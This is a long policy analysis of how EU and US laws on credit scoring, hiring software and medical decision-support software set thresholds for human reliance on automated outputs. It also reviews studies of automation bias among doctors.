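The judges set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Suppose three lenders each receive 100 applications from people with low scores. The first refuses 98 of them, which looks like OQ's case. The second refuses 70 after its officers have read the applicants' payslips and bank statements. The third uses a low score only as a reason to read the file more carefully, and refuses 30. The ruling almost certainly covers the scores sent to the first lender and probably doesn't cover those sent to the third, but lawyers could argue either side for the second.

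Even 98 refusals would not prove that the officer relied on the score. The officer might refuse those applicants because their payslips show that they cannot afford the repayments, and the same money troubles might have lowered their scores. A better test would be what officers do when the score and the rest of the file conflict. The CJEU did not have to address this problem because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determines whether and on what terms a lender makes a contract.

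It is also unclear whose reliance counts. The CJEU used a finding about how banks generally treat low scores, and did not examine how much the score contributed to OQ's refusal. General practice is easier to prove than one officer's reasoning, but a test based on general practice could fail to cover an applicant whose officer just followed the score while other officers at the same bank were more careful.

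The judges did not decide who has to prove reliance either. The lender has the best evidence, such as its approval records and instructions to staff. The applicant has none of this, and the agency may not have it. The judgment refers to the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. A national court could use that principle to put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency could reply that the principle only requires it to show that it has met its duties, and that it does not have to prove Article 22 is inapplicable.

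### Explaining a score

The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The Swiss banking-law site CDBF reports that the administrative court in Vienna thought she should receive at least the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score. The CJEU focused on whether she could use the explanation, which must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the agency must describe the procedure and principles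 it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the agency believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An agency can therefore no longer withhold details simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA tried to do with OQ.

Most applicants would find a plain account of what lowered their score more useful than a formula. A customer who learns that the agency counted someone else's unpaid bill against her can ask for a correction. But the agency can explain only its own score, and it may not know why a phone company would refuse someone a €10-a-month contract.

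The right to this explanation is certain only for automated decisions under Article 22. An agency could therefore refuse to explain a score by claiming that its clients do not draw strongly on it, and the applicant would need evidence about those clients to prove otherwise.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would revise several EU data laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The EU's data protection authorities thought the changes needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

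The member states resisted, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, also kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but proposed relaxing the exception for contracts so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

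The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not yet adopted one. Negotiations cannot begin until it does. Parliament's members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. Article 22 applies unchanged for now.

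The Council's spring drafts would probably leave the SCHUFA ruling intact, since they still refer to a "decision" based "solely" on automated processing. The relaxed exception would help banks more clearly than credit agencies, because the bank makes the contract with the applicant. An agency might argue that its score is necessary for the bank's contract, but the Wiesbaden court considered only whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

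### A legal status that depends on the client

The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk whatever the lender does with the score, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depends on how the lender uses it. The ruling therefore brings the law closer to expected harm, which depends on the follow rate. It relies on a court's finding about how banks behave, while the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act presume that a specific recommendation plays a decisive role.

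The drawback is that an agency may not know its own legal position. It could send the same applicant's score to two banks, one that refuses almost everyone with a low score and one that treats the score as a minor factor. The agency would have made an automated decision in the first case but only supplied information in the second. If the second bank later cut its staff and began to follow the scores, the agency's duties would change even if it kept using the same software.

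An agency could use its contracts to limit how heavily clients rely on its scores, but that would help only if the clients complied, since the CJEU's reasoning depends on what banks do with the score. It is safer to treat every score as a decision. A large credit agency can realistically do this, since it needs a legal basis as soon as any major client relies heavily on its scores. It is harder for a small developer that sells one scoring tool to landlords, insurers and employers and rarely hears how they use it.

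Lenders also have more reason to follow an accurate score, so an agency that improves its software may take on heavier duties. Those duties may be justified, even though they seem to punish good work. Automation bias tends to be worse with consistently accurate software, as Kahn and colleagues report, so a loan officer may be less likely to notice the few applicants whom an accurate score misjudges.

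Legislators could instead ask whether a person was meaningfully involved in the final decision, with the time and authority to reach a different result. A bank could answer that in advance, because it organises its officers' work. But if an officer's careful review were enough to take the whole process outside Article 22, the agency would again owe the applicant no explanation under that article. The officer would also struggle to judge the score without knowing which factors the agency had used, however much time the bank allowed.

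## Colorado, California and New York City: how much influence triggers the law

Suppose a company uses software to score everyone who applies for a sales job. A hiring manager reads every application, sees the score beside it and decides whom to interview. In the EU, this software would be high-risk however the manager used the scores. Three American laws look more closely at how much the score influences the manager, and each sets a different threshold:

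- **Colorado** covers an output that is a "non-de minimis factor" in an important decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and that affects the outcome, including by ranking, scoring or recommending. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.
- **California** covers tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The rules, which belong to the state's consumer privacy law, take effect for these tools on the same day.
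- **New York City** covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city has enforced this law, Local Law 144, since July 2023.

### One hiring tool under three laws

California's threshold is the hardest to reach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a tool substantially replaces a human decision only if the business uses its output without human involvement. The manager counts as involved only if they understand what the score means and how to use it, analyse the score and any other information relevant to the decision, and have the power to depart from the score based on that analysis. If the manager meets all three conditions, the scoring software falls outside the rules.

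These conditions concern how the manager works, not how often the manager disagrees with the software. A manager who studied every file could count as involved even if they followed every score, but one who only glanced at the files would not, because the conditions require analysis. The rules also apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, whereas Colorado's law has no such minimum.

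New York City's law applies only if a score substantially assists or replaces a manager's discretion. Under the city's implementing rules, this means the score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. The law does not apply if the manager gives the score the same weight as experience and references. Most managers who read a whole file never assign weights, so an employer can usually say that the score counted for no more than anything else.

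Colorado's definition of "materially influence" does not mention the manager, as the privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) points out. A score that moved an applicant from the interview list to the reject pile affected the outcome, even if the manager thought hard about it. But the Act lets the state's attorney general clarify the definition, and under his draft rules the manager's work matters again.

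The table applies the three laws to different versions of the same manager. The Colorado column reflects the attorney general's draft as of October 2026.

| What the manager does | Colorado | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records a decision on each file, then looks at the score and keeps to the decision | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| Reads file and score together and gives the score some weight | Presumed inside if the result matches the score, but the employer can rebut this | Outside, if the manager understands the score and can depart from it | Outside, unless the score outweighs every other criterion |
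| Opens each file but nearly always just follows the score | Inside when the result matches the score | Probably inside, for lack of real analysis | Inside, if the employer admits how much the score counts |

The laws also require different things of the employers they cover. New York City requires a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, a public summary of the results and a notice to candidates. California requires a detailed notice before the software is used. It also requires a chance to opt out or appeal to a person, with exceptions that include some hiring tools. Colorado requires a short notice before use. If an applicant is rejected there, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision.

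### Colorado's two tests for influence

In its August 2026 *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two readings of "de minimis". Under Standard 1, a factor would be de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so the law could apply even if other factors mattered much more. Under Standard 2, a factor would be de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor", which can be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role.

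Both versions presumed that a score or ranking materially influences a decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviews it before or while deciding, and the decision is consistent with it. They differed in how an employer could rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, the employer could show that the manager had recorded a judgement before seeing the score, a practice that also reduces over-reliance. Under Standard 2, the employer could show that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result, understood the subject and had authority to decide.

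Industry groups wanted the higher threshold. In its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's statutory test was significantly lower than California's. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), Attorney General Phil Weiser chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October. The draft kept the presumption, but employers can also rebut it with consistently applied fixed cut-offs, such as rejecting every applicant without a driving licence.

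Standard 2 brings Colorado much closer to California. A manager who understands the score, studies the rest of the file and has authority to decide would meet most of the requirements of both tests. The two remaining differences are that in Colorado the other information must also support the result and the employer must overcome a presumption.

The choice also gives a new meaning to "substantial factor," the phrase Colorado's earlier AI law of 2024 used to describe the systems it covered. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that a system met that law's test if it assisted a decision and was capable of altering it. Under Standard 2, the output must have played a large role in the decision.

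Crenshaw still objects that the law presumes influence even when a trained manager independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, so the trigger "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The objection is partly right. Suppose a manager rejects 100 low-scoring applicants and would have rejected 90 of them on their files alone. The score changed the result for ten people, but the presumption applies to all 100.

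Without the presumption, however, the ten would have to show that they were not among the 90, using evidence that only the employer has. The EU's Court of Justice left open who must prove reliance on a credit score, but Colorado's draft puts the burden on the employer. That seems fair, since an employer can ask its managers to note their reasons when they make decisions. Crenshaw wants the attorney general to drop the requirement that the output match the result and base the test on the manager's authority, understanding and independent review. Coverage would then depend mostly on how the employer describes its hiring process.

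Because the test applies to each decision, the law can cover the same software for one applicant but not the next. An employer must give notice before using the software to influence a decision, but it cannot know in advance which applicants its manager will judge independently. The safest course is to notify every applicant, which takes little effort because the Act accepts a prominent public notice.

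The rules are not yet final, but the Act requires the attorney general to adopt them by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups pressed for changes and more time to comply at a hearing on 26 October. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

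### Review that "does not default to the system output"

An applicant rejected under the material influence of the software can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The Act requires a reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

1. consider relevant primary evidence that is available, such as the application itself
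2. have training for the review
3. not "default to the system output"
4. have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors

The third requirement directly addresses automation bias, but it is hard to test because a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software may still be checking it carefully. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included rules meant to make deference less likely. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or a subordinate of that person, and managers could not pressure or punish the reviewer. No automated decision tool could help with the review.

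The August draft also required the reviewer to give a written justification for either approving or overriding the output, so disagreeing would take no more paperwork than agreeing. The attorney general has since revised the draft, but Crenshaw complains that the review rule is still more prescriptive than the Act.

One example in the August draft undercuts these safeguards. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but does not have to look at the underlying evidence. Yet the Act requires a reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence, and software can work as designed while applying a bad rule.

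Colorado provides meaningful review as a remedy after a bad result, but an employer can't use it to avoid the law beforehand. The finance industry wanted it to serve both purposes. In its *Letter to Colorado AG on ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), SIFMA, a securities industry association, argued that an output does not materially influence a decision if a qualified person meaningfully considers the case. Standard 2 largely accepts this argument.

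The argument has some merit, because an applicant whose file a skilled manager has already studied may gain little from a second look. Crenshaw adds that employers have less incentive to pay for careful review if it brings them no legal benefit. But the same finding removes the applicant's right to an explanation, so she would have to take the employer's word that the first review was careful. Three consumer and child-protection groups, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, urged the attorney general in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) to make clear that a decision is not exempt just because a person gives it a final "rubber stamp".

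### What Colorado leaves out

The Act applies only to decisions about a person in seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It excludes advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search and content moderation from its definition of consequential decisions, even though search results and recommendations can cause serious harm.

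The advertising exclusion in Colorado's Act appears to exempt software that chooses which social media users see a job advert. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat such software as high-risk.

Another exclusion covers tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review, provided they produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. It would cover a program that puts every CV into the same layout, but probably not one that writes "weak communicator" at the top of a summary.

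The Act excludes general chatbots on two conditions: nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one. A company therefore cannot rely on the policy alone if its sales staff promote the chatbot to recruiters.

The Act is less clear about a manager who ignores the policy and asks a general chatbot to rank 50 CVs. The developer has complied with the Act. But the condition about intention refers to "a person", which could include the manager. If it does, the exclusion would not apply and the employer would have to meet the Act's requirements. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay asked the attorney general to settle a similar doubt about the exclusion for summarising tools by stating that the law applies when someone uses ChatGPT to generate a score for a decision. This seems the better reading, because a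 score affects an applicant in the same way whether it comes from a chatbot or from specialised hiring software.

Colorado regulates other dangers from chatbots under a separate law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page describes this law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for responding to suicide and self-harm.

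### Why Colorado dropped the high-risk tier

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was closer to the EU's approach. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems and imposed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new Act omits that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Without those duties, the state no longer needed a high-risk tier, and the new Act refers instead to "covered" technology.

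Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses had criticised the risk-management and assessment duties as too broad. Polis convened a working group to respond to such concerns, and the new Act adopts several of the group's recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*.

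The state also faced outside pressure. A presidential executive order cited the 2024 law as an example of excessive state regulation and told the Justice Department to set up a task force for lawsuits over AI laws. The AI company xAI sued over the law's duties on algorithmic discrimination. The National Law Review reports that xAI and the attorney general jointly asked for a pause in enforcement, which a federal court granted on 27 April 2026. Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later. It made many of xAI's claims moot, so no court decided whether a state may impose such a duty of care.

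The consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay think the state has already conceded enough. They argue that the law exists to protect people from obscure and discriminatory tools, "not to make using them easier on businesses". They want detailed disclosures because, without them, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would struggle to prove that software was involved, let alone how it affected the decision.

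Even good disclosures are a poor substitute for testing. An applicant who learns that she scored 41 out of 100 can check whether the software had the right employment dates, but she cannot tell whether it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, because that requires data on many applicants. The Act lets her correct the facts behind the score, but not the score itself. An impact assessment under the 2024 law might have found such a pattern before the company rejected anyone.

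The state's older anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the new Act is fairly strict about human intermediaries in cases under those laws. A court can hold both the developer and the employer liable for a discriminatory decision that the software materially influenced, and must divide the fault between them. The developer is responsible only if the employer used the software as the developer intended, but the manager's decision does not automatically excuse the developer the way an intervening act might. Contracts that shift this liability from one company to the other are void.

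### How employers opted out in New York City

When employers judge for themselves whether software influences their decisions enough to trigger a law, few may post the documents it requires. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. Only 18 had posted a bias audit, and 13 had posted a notice for applicants.

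The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their managers relied on it too little for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or lawfully decided that its tool was out of scope. The public therefore could not find out how many employers had opted out.

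The audits that employers did publish may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that their managers gave the score too little weight for the law to apply.

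Colorado's presumption makes it harder for an employer to defend its decision that the law does not apply, because it needs evidence of independent review if the attorney general investigates. But the Act does not require an employer that considers itself outside the law to register or publish its reasons. EPIC told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the Act, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An employer that wrongly decides its manager was independent may therefore risk little more than having to send late notices.

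## Medical software: tiers for informing, driving and treating

The three American laws on automated decisions each set a single threshold for how much software must influence a decision for the law to apply. Medical regulators have tried to grade the influence instead. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed four categories for medical software that isn't part of a hardware device. The category depends partly on how close the software's output is to treatment, so a program that informs a doctor about a disease usually ranks below one that diagnoses it.

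### The forum's four categories

The framework in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) combines two factors. One is the patient's condition, which is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability, and otherwise serious or non-serious. The other is the significance of the software's output for the medical decision, which has three levels:

- **Inform:** the output sets out options or gathers information, and will not trigger action soon.
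- **Drive:** the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of a disease or helping a doctor to diagnose it.
- **Treat or diagnose:** someone, or another device, will act on the output immediately or soon.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

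Category IV has the highest impact on patients. Moving one column to the right or one row down lowers the category by one, unless it is already I, the lowest. One step in causal proximity therefore counts the same as one step in severity. The table omits the number of patients and the error rate, which are both terms in the formula for expected harm.

The left-hand column includes both software that advises and software that acts. Software that analyses brain scans to help choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV, although a doctor makes the choice. A phone app that detects by sound when a sleeper stops breathing, then plays a tone to wake them, acts without a human decision. The forum puts it in a lower category, III, because it does not expect the app's users to need help within minutes to avoid death or lasting harm.

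The forum offered the framework as a common vocabulary and left each country's legal classes in place.

### One skin program in three categories

Suppose a program analyses photographs of moles. If its manufacturer says it determines whether a mole is malignant, it belongs in category IV, because it diagnoses a disease that may be life-threatening. If the manufacturer says it tracks the mole's growth to supplement the other information a doctor uses, it belongs in category III. The forum gives both uses as examples. A version that only collected background information on skin cancer for the doctor would presumably fall in category II.

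The program could make the same mistakes in all three cases. Only the intended use changes, and the manufacturer defines it, much as under the AI Act. A manufacturer can also move its software up the table over time. MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance, created by international group* quotes a draft under which software could enter the market to "inform" and collect evidence to support a later claim to "drive" or "diagnose". This is a sensible way to test a product if doctors treat the early version as background. If they treat it as a diagnosis from the first day, their patients face the risks of category IV while the product is classified in a lower category.

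The forum was aware of this problem. It lists users' reliance on the output and their ability to detect errors among the factors that affect safety. But it based the categories only on what a statement of intended use can show, so a product's category does not depend on how often users actually follow its output.

The forum makes one allowance for weak reviewers. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, the forum treats the condition as critical, which raises software that drives treatment from category II to III. Yet one of its examples, a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients, stays in category II. That fits this rule only if a professional supports those patients, which the example doesn't mention.

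### Hazards from information

In January 2025 the forum supplemented the table with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025), known as N81. Most medical devices can injure people physically, for instance through heat or toxic materials, but software on its own usually harms them through information that is late, inappropriate or wrong. The forum advises manufacturers to count such indirect harm, including any "reduction of effectiveness" in how people make decisions. Under this approach, software that biases a hospital's decisions has done harm even if nobody can identify an injured patient.

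N81 also distinguishes degrees of autonomy. Between software that only advises and software that acts alone, it describes "conditionally autonomous" software, such as a program that clears normal findings itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The program looks advisory to the clinician, who decides on every scan it sends. But it acts alone on the scans it clears, so no one reviews a scan if the program misses a tumour and clears it. A regulator that gave the whole product one label would overlook either its advisory role or its autonomous one.

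### Europe's Rule 11

European law makes less allowance for software that only informs decisions. The EU's medical device regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, as the Johner Institute quotes it, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions belongs in class IIa, or higher if those decisions may cause death or irreversible harm. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the rule has put most medical software in class IIa, including most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. Manufacturers in that class need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which is generally not required in class I.

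In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a softer rule in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*. RAPS reports that a Commission official said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk. Lawyers disagree about the proposal's effect. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz reads it as making class I the general starting point for medical software, and calls this a fundamental change. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, almost all such software would still fall in class IIa or above.

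The wording helps explain how they can differ so much. The proposal uses the terms "inform" and "drive", as the forum's table does, and *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, by the industry association COCIR, criticizes them as too open to interpretation. A program that lists three possible treatments informs a doctor who considers all three, but it arguably drives the treatment if the doctor always prescribes the first.

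The answer also matters for the AI Act, whose product-safety route classifies products as high-risk only if they need an outside assessment. An AI program that dropped to class I would no longer be high-risk by that route. The proposal would also amend the Act's list of product laws, so the overlap between the two regimes may change in other ways.

### When American law exempts advice to doctors

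In the United States, some advisory software escapes the device rules altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its developers need no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

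1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

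The mole program fails the first criterion because it analyses medical images, so it remains a device however thoroughly a doctor reviews its output. The distinction between information and a pattern can be narrow. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device.

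The fourth criterion contains the main reason for the exemption. FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they built the algorithm and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag anything missing from the patient's record. A doctor who learns that the developer tested the algorithm on few people over 80 can give its advice less weight for a patient of 85.

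But the criterion concerns what the software allows doctors to do, so a developer can meet it even if most doctors never open the explanation. California's hiring rules, by contrast, depend on whether the manager actually analyses the score.

Software that advises patients or their carers cannot qualify for the exemption, because the third and fourth criteria refer only to health care professionals. Software could therefore be exempt when it gives a doctor a recommendation about a drug, but regulated as a device when it gives a patient the same recommendation. The exemption relies on users being able to check the basis of medical advice, which most patients lack the training to do. However, FDA handles tools for patients and carers under separate policies and doesn't enforce the rules against all of them.

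### What FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its nonbinding guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The agency's commissioner presented the changes as cutting unnecessary regulation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026).

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device, while software that offered a list of options could be exempt. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against single-recommendation software if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, so FDA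 could resume enforcement without a new law.

The National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. A doctor who consults the program because they are unsure which antibiotics would work also cannot easily tell whether it named one drug because only one is appropriate or because it overlooked another.

In 2022 FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. It has dropped most of that language but now says that such software fails the fourth, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same, and that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The examples give some indication of what it covers, since software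 that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can benefit from the new policy, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot.

FDA bases this rule on automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, calls the point controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the source is fair, but newer evidence from medicine suggests that doctors follow wrong advice even without an emergency.

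### Doctors who see wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell sharply on those mammograms, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

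These numbers exaggerate the damage. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap reflects help from the right ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a baseline, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group scored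 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

That average includes three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

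Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from the model. The table shows how often the radiologists matched the model's diagnosis when it was wrong.

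| What the radiologist saw | Agreement with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 63–80% (for the diagnosis ranked first) |

FDA long preferred lists to single recommendations, presumably because a list leaves the doctor a choice. In this experiment, radiologists who saw a list agreed with a wrong first answer at least twice as often as those who saw only one diagnosis. The comparison is rough, because the model made different mistakes in each format and some radiologists may have reached the same wrong answer on their own. Still, it gives little reason to think FDA's new tolerance of single recommendations makes doctors less critical.

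The results also raise doubts about the fourth criterion. Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did best overall, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors catch errors. But these radiologists agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses, rather than by helping them catch wrong ones as the law assumes.

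A doctor who reads a scan correctly may still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainees in breast imaging categorised scans and then chose how to manage the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they changed the patient's management to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.

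Experience sometimes protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave 19 out of 30 ratings of "unremarkable" without the AI and 7 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. An exemption that treats all licensed professionals as equally able reviewers ignores this difference.

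Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which no real patient was at risk. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of physicians who did and did not receive a chatbot's assessment before the consultation, and could not tell the two sets apart. This suggests that the physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot. It doesn't show that they would have caught its errors, because the researchers did not compare how physicians responded to correct advice with how they responded to incorrect advice.

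Doctors can also do better with AI than without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A doctor who follows some wrong advice can still make better decisions overall if the software is right often enough.

### When the software is better than its reviewer

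The opposite problem arises when doctors reject correct advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. The physicians with access scored 76% on written cases and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the gap may reflect how the physicians questioned the model, but giving physicians the final say did not preserve the model's accuracy.

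Newer systems have widened the gap on some tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

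The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. But many hospitals have no specialist available, so the person checking the software may well be a generalist. The study was also a simulation and, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), "did not establish patient outcomes".

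That check improves overall accuracy only if it fixes more diagnoses than it spoils:

**share of wrong diagnoses fixed × (1 − accuracy) > share of right diagnoses spoiled × accuracy**

The table shows the largest share of the software's correct diagnoses that a reviewer can change to wrong ones before review does more harm than good. The first column of results assumes that the reviewer fixes 36% of the software's mistakes, the rate at which Microsoft's physicians solved the cases. That is generous, because the cases the software gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the second column assumes 10%.

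| Software's accuracy | Limit if the reviewer fixes 36% of mistakes | Limit if the reviewer fixes 10% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 19% | 5% |
| 83% | 7% | 2% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.5% |

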